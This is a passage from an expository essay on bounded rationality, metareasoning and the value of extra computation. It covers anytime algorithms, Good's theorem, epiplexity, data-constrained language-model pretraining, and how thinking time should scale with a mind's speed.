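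Under the looser standard, a single universal program can work for any deadline. The designer finds the best program for a deadline of one second, then for two, four, eight and so on. The universal program runs these in turn and keeps the best answer so far. If the deadline turns out to be t, one of the doubling deadlines lies between t and 2t, and the program for it is at least as good as the best program for t. Running every program up to and including that one takes less than 4t, so a machine four times as fast will finish by t.

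Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. The deadline is equally likely to come at any point in the next 10 seconds. The best that any program can achieve on the original machine is 0.25, for instance by running only the 5-second procedure. The universal program runs the 2-second procedure twice, because it is the best choice for both 2-second and 4-second deadlines, and then runs the 7-second one. On the original machine this program is worth 0.16, because the 7-second procedure would finish one second after the latest possible deadline. On a machine four times as fast, all three runs finish within 2.75 seconds and the program is worth 0.55.

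The universal program still needs a stopping rule. If a signal marks the deadline, the program can stop then. If the result instead loses value at a steady rate as time passes, the designer has to supply a target quality, much like Simon's aspiration level, and setting the target requires knowing that rate.

The best program for a faster machine is never worse than the best one for a slower machine, because the faster machine could always run the slower machine's program and wait. But the best program may be a different one. If the machine in the example becomes twice as fast, running only the seven-second procedure is worth 0.455, compared with 0.375 for running only the five-second one. In the two-option example, a myopic program would still stop after one simulation on a machine a million times faster, so it would hardly use the extra speed.

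Russell and Subramanian speculate that good designs will stay much the same over a fairly wide range of machine speeds. They make exceptions for machines so small that a minor change alters the best design, and for machines powerful enough to compute the ideal decision. Their examples involve a machine only four times as fast, so they are weak evidence about a millionfold speed-up.

Adding processors reduces delay only up to a point, after which only faster processors can reduce it further. Radner (1996), in *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, describes an "iron law of delay", under which large problems take longer than small ones even with unlimited processors working in parallel. If each processor can add two numbers at a time, adding a thousand numbers takes at least ten rounds and adding a million takes at least twenty.

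### What metareasoning costs

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, studied how an agent should divide its time between planning how to solve a problem and actually solving it. They call this the metareasoning-partition problem, and they include the time it takes to work out the division:

total time = time solving + time planning + time working out the division

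The last term is a small constant in their models, because a formula gives the ideal division. The regress therefore stops after two levels.

In a simple model, the agent chooses only when to stop and does no planning. The quality of its answer after t seconds is 1 − e<sup>−kt</sup>, which rises quickly and then levels off, and each second reduces utility by c. The agent should stop after ln(k/c)/k seconds. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, this is 9.16 seconds, for a net utility of 0.23. If c doubles to 0.08, the agent should stop after 2.23 seconds, and the net utility drops to 0.02.

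These figures assume that applying the formula takes a hundredth of a second. This analysis would cancel out the whole benefit of working on the problem after nearly six seconds in the less urgent case, but after only 0.27 seconds in the more urgent one, so metareasoning has to be faster when time is more valuable.

Planning can save time overall by making the later work faster. Suppose the agent needs an answer at 90% of full quality, and each second of planning raises k by 0.05. Without planning, the work would take 23 seconds. The fastest approach is to plan for 4.8 seconds and work for 6.8, which halves the total time. If each second of planning raised k by less than about 0.004, the agent should not plan. All these results depend on the agent already knowing how quickly its work improves the answer and how much planning helps.

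A crude rule for deciding how much to think can also be worth the computation it requires. Icard simulated agents that draw random samples from a model of the world before making a decision. The possible outcomes had utilities from 0 to 100, and each sample subtracted 1.5 on average. Among agents that always drew the same number of samples, the best drew two or three and averaged 67.4. Another agent used a simple table to choose between one and fifteen samples, depending on how much each would subtract. It averaged 68.5, even after a deduction equal to one extra sample for consulting the table.

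Icard suggests that an equally simple reflex could decide, after each bout of thinking, whether to think more or act. The agent could then reason about its own reasoning to any depth without a regress, because the reflex involves no deliberation. Icard only sketched this part of the proposal and did not test it.

The problem is harder if the world changes while the agent thinks, as it does for a drone in the wind. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues study agents that choose at each step between thinking and following their current plan. They prove that finding the best policy for when to think is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the work of planning. But they consider the best policy impractical to find. Their method may require running the planner to the end, so the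 agent would solve the whole problem to decide whether to work on it. The agent would also need to know beforehand how the planner would progress, and deciding how to divide its time between planning and metareasoning would start the regress again.

Lin and colleagues define the metareasoning gap to measure how much there is to gain. It is the expected cost of following the agent's initial plan, divided by the expected cost under the best policy for when to think. As they can't compute the best policy, they replace its cost with that of the best plan if thinking were free. This gives an upper limit on the gap. They calculated it for simulated worlds in which an agent crosses a grid of 100 × 100 cells in the wind:

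| Simulated world | Cost of initial plan | Cost of best plan with free thinking | Upper limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stays still while thinking; cost of thinking varies between tests | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| The same, but cost of acting varies between tests | 767 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Thinking and acting are very costly at the start | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Wind moves the agent while it thinks, and recovery is hard | 251 | 66 | 3.8 |
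| Wind moves the agent while it thinks, and recovery is easier | 119 | 66 | 1.8 |

They then tested an approximate method, which predicts the benefit of another round of planning from the improvement in the last one. In the worlds where the agent stayed still and every location carried the same penalty, this method did better than every simpler rule, including the best fixed amount of planning. Where the starting point carried a high penalty, the agent correctly moved away before planning much. But when the wind could carry the agent somewhere hard to escape from, it was near-optimal to plan for one to three rounds and then move. With the approximate method, the agent sometimes planned for longer and got stuck.

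It did much better once there was an easier way back, even though the gap at the start was smaller. Lin and colleagues explain that the gap had grown at many other points on the grid, so its size at the start is an imperfect guide to what metareasoning can achieve. They also tried predicting the benefit of several rounds of planning at once, but errors accumulated and the results were poor.

Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, argues that perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, while a moderate amount can do better than either. Sezener compares this to training a neural network, where random changes take little computation but rarely help, and Newton's method finds a very good change but takes a lot. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, makes many imprecise changes that each take little computation, and it often achieves more with the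 same total. This is only an analogy, but it fits what Lin and colleagues found when they tried to predict further ahead.

### Whether anyone can choose the best program

Economists have often assumed that people with limited time choose the best procedure for making decisions. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) explains why this looks inconsistent. If people make imperfect choices because better ones would take too much effort, they would presumably choose their procedures imperfectly for the same reason.

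In Lipman's example, a person can take $100 or a prize that depends on a 500-digit number. The prize is nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The person can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime, so another option is to test it by computer. The person may not know how long the test would take, which adds the option of looking for a book of algorithms. Each new option brings new uncertainty, which brings more options.

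Lipman proves that this process has an end point, a set of options that already includes every available way of reducing the person's uncertainty about those options. Reaching it generally means continuing the construction beyond every finite level. The person doesn't have to go through these levels, because they are only steps in building the model. Once the model is complete, it is consistent to assume that the person picks whichever option seems best, because every available way of thinking more is already one of the options.

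Lipman's proof answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't help anyone make a decision. It doesn't show how to construct the set of options, and it takes as given the person's estimate of how good each option is, which may be badly wrong. Lipman also notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

Radner doubts that optimisation can describe real organisations, and gives two reasons why they fall short of it. The first is that deciding rationally uses up resources. An army that tests artillery shells destroys each shell it fires, so it should decide after every test whether another is worthwhile. Ordinary decision theory can handle this, and in principle it can also handle the resources used for memory, communication and routine calculation. The second reason, which Radner calls truly bounded rationality, is computational uncertainty, meaning that people don't know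 everything that follows from what they know. For example, managers at the telephone company AT&T may know a lot about the industry without knowing what business strategy to follow for the next five years. Radner suspects that this uncertainty matters at least as much in business as uncertainty about events, but doesn't claim to have scientific evidence for it.

Designing a firm's decision rules is the same kind of problem, and Radner thinks nobody can do it optimally. This is a serious objection to using bounded optimality to guide design, though not to using it to compare designs. One reply is that nobody has to identify the best rules if competition eliminates firms with bad ones. Another is that a program can improve through learning, as the mail sorter's can. Both replies work best when similar decisions recur often and the results are clear, as in sorting letters but not in choosing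 a five-year strategy.

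## What thinking can add when no new information arrives

Radner's managers may already have the evidence for a better strategy than the one they follow. They might find that strategy by thinking more, but they could not work out what a competitor will announce next year. However fast they think, there is a limit to how good their decision can be until they get new information.

### The fixed-information ceiling

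The fixed-information ceiling is the expected value of the best decision that unlimited computation could produce from the evidence already in hand. That evidence includes all the reasoner's memories and data, and the rules of whatever it is dealing with. To derive the ceiling, let Q(a) be the expected utility of option a given everything that follows from this evidence. The reasoner may not know Q(a), just as it may not know a remote digit of π, but thinking can't change its value.

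Suppose the reasoner would choose option α now and option α<sub>T</sub> after thinking. Whatever method it uses, α<sub>T</sub> is still one of the original options, so Q(α<sub>T</sub>) can't exceed the largest Q available. Therefore:

gain from thinking = Q(α<sub>T</sub>) − Q(α) ≤ (largest Q of any option) − Q(α)

The reasoner doesn't know these values, so it must average over what they might be. The most it can expect to gain, before subtracting any losses caused by the thinking itself, is the value of learning every Q before choosing. This has the same form as the value of perfect information, but the reasoner learns only what its evidence implies, not how the world will turn out. Horvitz and colleagues' value of perfect computation applies the same idea to one medical program.

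In the two-option example, Q for the uncertain option is its frequency of success. Unlimited simulation would reveal that frequency and gain 0.125 on average, raising the expected value to at most 0.625. Knowing whether the option will succeed would gain 0.25 on average, so thinking can provide at most half the value of perfect information. These averages hide differences between cases. If the frequency turns out to be 0.9, the reasoner takes the uncertain option and has gained 0.4 by thinking, while knowing the outcome would add only another 0.05. If the frequency turns out to be 0.5, thinking has gained nothing, and knowing the outcome would add 0.25. In this example, observation is worth most when thinking has shown that the options are equally good.

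The most the traveller can gain by thinking depends on how much can be predicted from the pressure readings in the notebook. If the best possible forecast from those readings would be right 80% of the time, thinking can add at most 1.7 of the 4.5 that perfect information would add, or 38%. At 95% accuracy it can add at most 3.8, or 84%, and at 60% it can add nothing. Even with 4,100 subjective years to think, the traveller could do no better than a slow meteorologist who had finished the calculation.

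Thinking can also help the traveller decide what to observe next, such as which of several barometers to read. But the traveller benefits only once they read the barometer and so get new information.

The ceiling also depends on the reasoner's model of the world, which counts as part of its evidence. If the simulator in the two-option example succeeds 70% of the time but the real option succeeds only 40% of the time, more simulation will make the reasoner more confident in the wrong choice. It will choose an option worth 0.4 over one worth 0.5, and only observation could correct the mistake.

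### Good's theorem on free information

The ceiling is an upper limit on what thinking can add. A theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967 seems to set the matching lower limit, because it shows that free information never lowers the expected quality of a choice. But the theorem applies to an ideal reasoner, whose expected utility rises if there is any chance that the result of a free experiment will change the choice.

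Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof, which the first simulation in the two-option example can illustrate. Each entry below is the probability of a result multiplied by the expected value of an option after that result:

| Result of the simulation | Take the known option | Take the uncertain option |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Failure | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 |

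A reasoner that chooses without the simulation has to pick one column and gets its total, 0.5. If it sees the result first, it can pick the larger entry in each row, which gives 0.333 + 0.25 = 0.583. Picking the best entry in every row never gives less than picking the best column, whatever the numbers are.

Others found this argument before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to a neglected version that Hosiasson published in 1931. Frank Ramsey's unpublished note from the 1920s used a graph instead of a table. The graph plots the expected utility of the best option against the probability of some uncertain event. Each option is a straight line, and the curve follows the highest line at each point, so it can bend upwards but never downwards. If an experiment will move the probability up or down, and the possible new values average to the present one,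 the curve's average height at the new values is at least its height at the present one.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's general conclusion "clearly false." Skyrms states several of its assumptions. The experiment must not change the situation, which rules out lighting a match to check that it is dry, since the test uses up the match. The reasoner must also be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best option, so someone who expects to be brainwashed after seeing the result may be better off not looking.

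Whether the theorem holds also depends on the decision theory. It holds in Savage's, which keeps the state of the world separate from the act. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what the act would be evidence for. In Newcomb's problem, a chooser can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that visibly contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the chooser would take that box alone, so evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box. Suppose the chooser may look inside the closed box first, and the predictor is just as accurate about people who have this chance. After looking, the chooser would take both boxes whatever was there, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty. Skyrms concludes that an evidential decision theorist would refuse the free look.

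### Reasoners that are unsure of their own logic

Good's ideal reasoner gains nothing from thinking, because its probabilities already reflect everything that follows from its evidence. Thinking helps only reasoners that fall short of this ideal, and the original proof doesn't cover them.

Skyrms shows that the theorem can still hold for pure thought if the reasoner trusts its future beliefs. This means that if it learned now that it would give a claim a probability of 70% after thinking, it would give the claim 70% now. Its present probability is then the average of the probabilities it might end up with, and the theorem follows from Ramsey's curve. The argument applies whether the beliefs change because of an experiment or an hour's reflection.

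But the reasoner may not deserve that trust. Suppose the known option in the two-option example is worth 0.6. Without thinking, the reasoner takes it. One simulation, properly used, raises the expected value of the choice to 0.633. Now suppose the reasoner keeps simulating until it gets a success, then forgets the failures. It will always end with an estimate of 2/3 and take the uncertain option, which is worth only 0.5 on average. Its decision is then worse by 0.1 than if it hadn't thought at all, even though the simulations were free and accurate. It could have spotted the problem beforehand by noticing that its estimate was bound to rise. People who look only for arguments on one side make a similar mistake.

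Icard notes that when programs choose their own computations, their learned estimates of what a computation is worth also routinely violate the condition, and sometimes don't even form a proper set of probabilities. A reasoner that fails the condition loses the guarantee that thinking helps, though it may still benefit from thinking. Icard credits Russell and Wefald's Othello program, which relied on such estimates, with searching thirteen times more efficiently than alpha-beta.

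Another question is where a reasoner's probabilities for logical claims come from. Icard mentions that philosophers often credit Ian Hacking's 1967 paper with first suggesting that limited reasoners be described using impossible worlds. Someone who hasn't calculated a digit of π treats all ten values as possible, although nine of them contradict arithmetic. Calculating the digit eliminates those nine, much as an observation would. We can then work out the value of the calculation in the usual way, but only if we have probabilities for the impossible cases. The standard probability axioms don't provide them, because they give every contradiction a probability of zero.

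Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, supplies such probabilities by treating them as prices in a market, where a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. A share in any particular value for a remote digit of π should therefore cost about 10 cents, unless some fast method can predict the digit.

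Garrabrant and colleagues proved that these probabilities become consistent in the long run, and that the algorithm comes to trust its own later probabilities in roughly the sense that Skyrms requires. So a reasoner can start out unsure of its own logic and still approach the condition for Good's theorem. But the guarantees apply only in the limit, so they don't establish how good the probabilities will be after a particular amount of thinking. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

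### Why computation seems to add nothing

Information theory seems to set a much stricter limit on thought. In Claude Shannon's theory, information is a reduction in uncertainty, and its unit is the bit, the amount that the result of a fair coin toss provides. The mutual information I(X; W) is the average number of bits that X reveals about W. Suppose some process W produces data X, and someone then computes Y from X without any further access to W. The data processing inequality is:

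I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

A forecast made from the traveller's notebook can't contain more information about Saturday's weather than the readings in the notebook do. This agrees with the fixed-information ceiling. The puzzle comes from a related result, that applying a deterministic procedure to data can't increase the total Shannon information in it.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the puzzle with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It received the rules but no human games, and became better than any human player. The rules and the training method fit into a short program. Once the program's source of random numbers is fixed, its output is fully determined, so the output contains no information by Shannon's measure. Yet the trained network holds megabytes of numbers that encode openings, tactics and the value of each piece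 in different positions.

A different measure, Kolmogorov complexity, gives almost the same result. It is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A short program that runs all of AlphaZero's training would produce the network, so the network's complexity is small too.

Both measures assume an observer with unlimited computation, who could work out perfect play from the rules and would learn nothing from AlphaZero. Everyone else faces a great deal of computational uncertainty in chess. The rules determine the value of every position under perfect play, so a player could reach perfect play by thought alone, and no one can do better than that against a perfect opponent. The data processing inequality still holds, so AlphaZero's training revealed nothing about matters that the rules leave open, such as which opening a particular opponent prefers.

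### What a limited observer can extract

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes the observer's limits into account. Suppose the observer wants to describe a dataset in as few bits as possible. It can write a program that captures the patterns in the data, then record whatever the program fails to predict. The program has to run within a time limit T. The best program is the one that minimises:

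(length of the program) + (expected number of bits needed to record the data, given the program)

For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity (short for epistemic complexity) of the data, which measures the structure that the observer can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

A string of alternating zeros and ones has little entropy and little epiplexity. A record of coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program can only assign even odds to every toss. Data with many complicated but learnable patterns have high epiplexity.

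Computation can increase both quantities. A pseudorandom generator turns a short seed, say 256 bits, into a much longer string, say a million bits, that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. An observer with unlimited computation could try every seed, so for that observer the string contains only 256 bits of information. Finzi and colleagues prove, assuming such generators exist, that the string has nearly a million bits of entropy for an observer limited to fast programs. The generator has created information for this observer, though none of it is useful.

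To see when computation produces useful structure, they trained language models on cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, either on or off, and a simple rule determined each cell's next state from its own state and its two neighbours'. The models had to predict the row after 48 steps:

| Rule | Behaviour of the cells | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 15 | Regular, repeating patterns | The model quickly learned to predict the result |
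| Rule 30 | Close to random | The model made no progress |
| Rule 54 | A mixture of order and disorder, with moving patterns that collide | The model kept improving slowly as it used more computation |

All three rules are equally short, but only rule 54 produced data with high epiplexity. How much a limited reasoner gains from further computation therefore depends heavily on the problem. The gains soon ended for rule 15, never appeared for rule 30, and continued throughout training for rule 54.

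In another experiment, the researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells, hid h of the starting cells from the model, and had it predict the result. The model's error fell to h bits and stayed there. No method could do better, because the hidden cells leave exactly that much uncertainty. But the computation needed to reach this limit grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if the model had to consider all 2<sup>h</sup> possibilities. At that rate, a machine a million times faster could handle only about 20 more hidden cells in the same time.

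Financial markets may have the same gap between having data and extracting its structure. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Financial Epiplexity*, argues that a trader can see every price and still miss a pattern because finding it takes too much computation. For example, someone who sees only the prices from a simulator of financial crises has to discover that falling prices force some investors to sell, which pushes prices down further. Someone who has the simulator's code may have very little left to learn from the prices. The argument is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how much undiscovered structure real markets contain.

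Epiplexity explains how AlphaZero could learn so much from the rules of chess. To an observer with limited computation, those rules are very different from the results of thousands of hours of self-play. This doesn't raise the fixed-information ceiling, which is already defined for unlimited computation. Epiplexity also measures how much structure there is, not how useful that structure is for a decision.

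Finzi and colleagues trained one model on records of chess games that listed the moves and then the final position, and another on the same games with the final position first. The second order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity, because the model had to infer how the position arose. After further training, the second model was much better than the first at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

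Epiplexity can fall as computation increases. On rule 54, a model with little computation had to learn how the moving patterns behave and collide. Above a certain computation budget, a model that could work through the steps one at a time suddenly did better, probably because it had learned to apply the rule itself. That takes a much shorter program, so epiplexity dropped while the predictions improved. A mind with enough computation may likewise need fewer shortcuts than one with less.

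For real text, Finzi and colleagues use published scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of data. They estimate that, as computation grows without limit, the structure a model can extract from a dataset of D tokens (words or parts of words) approaches a maximum proportional to D<sup>1−β</sup>, where β describes how fast more data reduces the error. If β is 0.3, ten times as much text raises the maximum about fivefold. But the scaling laws come from particular ways of training models, so other methods might have a different maximum.

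### Training on a fixed stock of text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested how much more a language model can learn from the same text with better training methods. This matters because training computation grows about fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows only about 3%. They limited the training text to 200 million tokens and increased the computation. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

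The standard recipe uses extra computation to go over the text more times or to train a larger model, one with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Both helped at first and then made the loss worse, because the models had begun to overfit, or fit quirks of their training text that didn't carry over to new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss with this recipe was 3.75.

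Kim and colleagues then used much stronger regularisation, which discourages overfitting. Their method was weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero during training. For the largest models, the best setting was about thirty times the usual one. With the settings retuned for each size, larger models now did better every time. With N as the number of parameters in billions, the loss followed the formula:

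loss = 0.05/N<sup>1.02</sup> + 3.43

The first term shrinks towards zero as the model grows, so 3.43 is the estimated loss of an infinitely large model trained with this recipe.

Next they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. With 300 million parameters in each model, the estimated floor for an unlimited number of models was 3.34. An ensemble of just three did better than the estimated floor for a single infinitely large model. One explanation is that text contains many useful patterns and each model learns a different selection of them.

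The best settings for a single model were not the best for a large ensemble. Training each member for longer, with less weight decay, made it overfit more on its own but lowered the ensemble's estimated floor to 3.27. Increasing both the number of models and their size lowered the floor to 3.17.

| Recipe, using the same 200 million tokens | Best loss, measured or estimated |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 |
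| Strong regularisation, unlimited model size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number and size of models | 3.17 |

They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last result. That figure relies on extrapolating to infinity twice, but the improvement doesn't depend on extrapolation. An ensemble they actually trained, of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times the text.

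Someone who had tried only the standard recipe could easily have concluded that 200 million tokens can't support a loss below 3.75 and that further computation is harmful. The estimate of 3.43 would also have been misleading, even though it allowed for an infinitely large model. A measured plateau may reflect the limits of the method rather than those of the evidence, as it does for the myopic rule in the two-option example. The lowest loss achievable with these 200 million tokens is unknown, and 3.17 is only an estimate of how low one family of methods can go.

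More text would still help a great deal. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens and estimated that, with unlimited text, all three of their main recipes would reach a loss of about 1.9. On these figures, better use of computation lowers the loss from 3.75 to 3.17, a little under a third of the way to 1.9. Closing the rest of the gap would take more text or a method that nobody has found yet. This split is rough because the 1.9 estimate comes from only four dataset sizes.

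Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters, had it generate new text, and trained a second model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original. The second model did better than the best single model they had trained directly at that size, and roughly matched the 3.43 estimated for an infinitely large one. This is consistent with the data processing inequality. The generated text can't have contained any new information about the world, but the first model had not extracted everything from the original tokens, so the second could still gain. They suggest that the method works because it is a hidden form of ensembling.

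The improvements also appeared in practical tests. Kim and colleagues further trained copies of an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single copy trained in the usual way on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%.

These experiments are the closest available to a mind thinking for a very long time about fixed evidence, but the models had outside help. The researchers chose the settings by checking the loss on separate text, whereas a mind with only the 200 million tokens would have to set some of them aside for this. The researchers also used ideas from decades of earlier work, such as ensembling. The results show that the text supported much better predictions than the standard recipe could make, but they don't show that a model trained on that text would have discovered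 how to make them.

### Fixed-data results from 2026

Before this work, the usual advice was to repeat text only a few times. *q0* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues that repeated text is almost as useful as new text for about four passes and then loses value. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that strong regularisation and ensembles keep helping well past the point where ordinary training overfits. It treats them as alternatives to pre-pretraining, an extra training stage before the main one, since all three are ways to use computation when text has run out.

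Some newer scaling laws seem to contradict Kim and colleagues. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a formula in which the loss rises with:

a/N<sup>α</sup> + b/T<sup>β</sup> + cN<sup>γ</sup>/D<sup>δ</sup>

Here N is the size of the model, T is the number of examples used in training, counting repeats, and D is the number of distinct examples. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The first term is the penalty for a model that is too small, the second for too little training, and the third for overfitting. If D stays fixed, unlimited training removes only the second term. Increasing N then reduces the first term but raises the third, so beyond some size a larger model does worse even with infinite computation.

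Kim and colleagues found that larger models kept improving, but they retuned the regularisation for each size, while Bryant and Liu's constants apply to one training recipe at a time. Bryant and Liu's formula predicted the results of larger runs better than its rivals in 16 of 18 comparisons, so it is a good guide to how a given recipe will perform, but not to how well a better recipe could do with the same data.

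*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) includes this distinction in its definitions by considering the lowest loss that a model of each size can reach when the text is fixed, computation is unlimited, and the researcher may tune the number of passes, the weight decay and other settings. This loss is close to the limit of what computation can achieve with fixed information, but only for one type of model and one broad way of training it.

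Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, studied what happens when computation is limited too. Using 100 million tokens, they first showed that an earlier recipe, which kept the same settings at every scale, gets worse once computation exceeds a modest level. They then tested settings on 110 combinations of model size, dataset size and number of passes over the data, and fitted formulas to predict the best settings for larger runs. For example, the best weight decay increases with model size and the number of passes, and decreases with the amount of text.

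With these formulas and ensembles, more computation lowered the loss throughout the range studied. The earlier recipe reached its best loss, 3.35, at a budget of 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations. The new recipe reached 3.27 at the same budget, so the change in method alone lowered the loss by 0.08. Ten times as much computation then lowered it by about another 0.07, to just under 3.20.

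## How much longer a faster mind should think

An improvement like the one in Baron and colleagues' models is worth having only if it justifies the time and other resources the extra computation uses, and a faster machine needs less time. How much more a faster mind should think depends on how its decisions improve as it thinks and what it loses by waiting.

### Performance profiles and anytime algorithms

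*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot that has to classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The objects arrive at irregular intervals, and the longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right. A program that needs ten seconds and returns nothing before then is useless when the robot has only nine, and does no better with twenty. Dean and Boddy recommend anytime algorithms, which a user can interrupt at any moment and still get an answer, and whose answers improve predictably with more time.

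A performance profile shows the expected quality of an answer after each amount of thinking. Dean and Boddy distinguish profiles that jump from nothing to full value after a fixed time, profiles that rise in a straight line, with or without a limit, and profiles that rise more and more slowly. In all of these profiles, more thinking never makes the answer worse, so they don't cover reasoners that mislead themselves by thinking longer.

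Boddy and Dean (1989), in *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems*, measured profiles for a simulated courier robot on a grid where obstacles fill a fifth of the squares. A robot that works its way around obstacles as it meets them takes about three times as long as it would on a clear, direct route. With a complete planned path, it takes 1.07 times as long. The time saved grows linearly as the robot plans more of the path, until the path is complete. The profile for choosing the order of the deliveries instead rises quickly and then flattens out.

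Boddy and Dean round the figures to 3 and 1, so planning one square saves the time it takes to cross two. Suppose the robot crosses a square every second. If planning a square takes five seconds, the robot should never stand still to plan, though it can plan later paths while it walks. On a computer ten times as fast, planning a square takes half a second and saves two seconds, so the robot should plan each path completely before setting off. On a computer a million times as fast, it should do the same planning, because there is nothing left to plan. No computer can reduce the walking time to less than a third of what it was without a plan.

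*Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) uses an intensive-care case to compare a method that improves quickly at first with one that does better in the long run. If the patient's condition suddenly worsens, the program should switch to the quick method, and in an extreme emergency it should use a stored rule that needs hardly any calculation. A faster computer can make slower methods worth using. Suppose a stored rule is worth 0.6 immediately, a full analysis is worth 0.9 after ten minutes, and each minute of delay subtracts 0.05. The analysis has a net value of only 0.4, so the rule is better. On a computer ten times as fast, the analysis takes one minute and its net value is 0.85. The right methods for a fast mind therefore include some that are too slow for anyone to use at present.

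### Speed as a fall in price

Let t be the subjective time that a mind spends on a decision, and V(t) the expected value of the decision it then makes. If the mind runs s times as fast as a human one, the thinking takes t/s of clock time. If each unit of clock time costs c, then:

net value = V(t) − ct/s

Each unit of subjective time spent thinking sacrifices c/s in value, so making the mind a million times faster has the same effect as dividing c by a million. When returns diminish smoothly, the mind should stop when one more unit of thinking would add exactly c/s to the value of the decision.

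Whatever the shape of V, a faster mind never has a reason to do less thinking, and it can't end up worse off. A 1% speed-up is worth about 1% of what the mind currently loses through delay. If that loss is small, the mind gains little from a small speed-up, but a large one may be worth more because it makes further thinking worthwhile.

How much further thinking it makes worthwhile depends on the shape of V.

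### Four shapes of return

Suppose that each unit of thinking removes a fixed fraction of what is still wrong with the decision. The shortfall from the best possible decision is then Ae<sup>−kt</sup>, where A is the shortfall before any thinking and k measures how fast it shrinks. The mind should minimise this shortfall plus the cost of delay, ct/s. The sum is smallest when Ake<sup>−kt</sup> = c/s, which gives:

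t = ln(Aks/c)/k

If Aks is less than c, the mind should act at once. Otherwise, multiplying s by a million adds ln(1,000,000)/k, or 13.8/k, to the best thinking time. A million is about 2<sup>20</sup>, so this extra time is enough for the shortfall to halve about twenty more times.

Horvitz and Breese's simple model has this shape. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the agent stops after 9.16 seconds with a net utility of 0.23, having lost 0.40 by acting on an imperfect answer and 0.37 through delay. An agent a million times as fast should think for 147 subjective seconds, about sixteen times as long, which takes 0.00015 seconds of clock time. Its net utility is 0.99999 because it loses almost nothing to imperfection or delay.

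Random sampling often has slower returns, in which doubling the thinking only halves the shortfall. The shortfall is then A/t, and the best thinking time is:

t = √(As/c)

A mind that runs a million times faster should do a thousand times as much thinking. Its total loss, including delay, then falls to a thousandth of what it was. If the shortfall is A/t<sup>p</sup> for some other power p, the best amount of thinking grows as s<sup>1/(p+1)</sup>, where s is the mind's speed. If halving the shortfall takes four times as much thinking, p is 1/2 and a million-fold speed-up justifies ten thousand times as much thinking.

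Gains that never level off justify still more. Suppose that V(t) = B ln t, so every doubling of thinking time adds the same amount, 0.69B. The next unit of thinking adds B/t, and setting this equal to c/s gives:

t = Bs/c

The best amount of thinking is now proportional to speed. A mind a million times as fast should do a million times as much thinking, which takes the same clock time as before. The net value of its thinking rises by B ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8B. If the possible outcomes have limited value, the fixed-information ceiling prevents any decision from improving like this forever, but a profile could follow this curve for twenty doublings before it flattened out.

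The last shape is a threshold, as with a proof that is worth nothing until it is complete. If the proof takes W units of subjective time and is worth P, its net value is P − cW/s. The mind should attempt it only if:

s > cW/P

Suppose the proof would take 1,000 subjective years, and each year spent waiting for it cancels a tenth of its value. The critical speed is then 100 times human speed. A mind only fifty times as fast as a human one shouldn't start. At 200 times human speed, the mind keeps half the proof's value, and at 1,000 times it keeps 90%. At a million times, it keeps 99.99% and finishes in under nine hours. However fast it is, the mind should never think about the proof for more than 1,000 subjective years, because the proof is finished by then.

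To compare these shapes, consider a mind that would think for an hour at human speed and now becomes a million times faster:

| How the decision improves | Best subjective time now | Clock time |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall halves every ten minutes | 4.3 hours | 0.016 seconds |
| Shortfall halves when thinking time doubles | 1,000 hours (six weeks) | 3.6 seconds |
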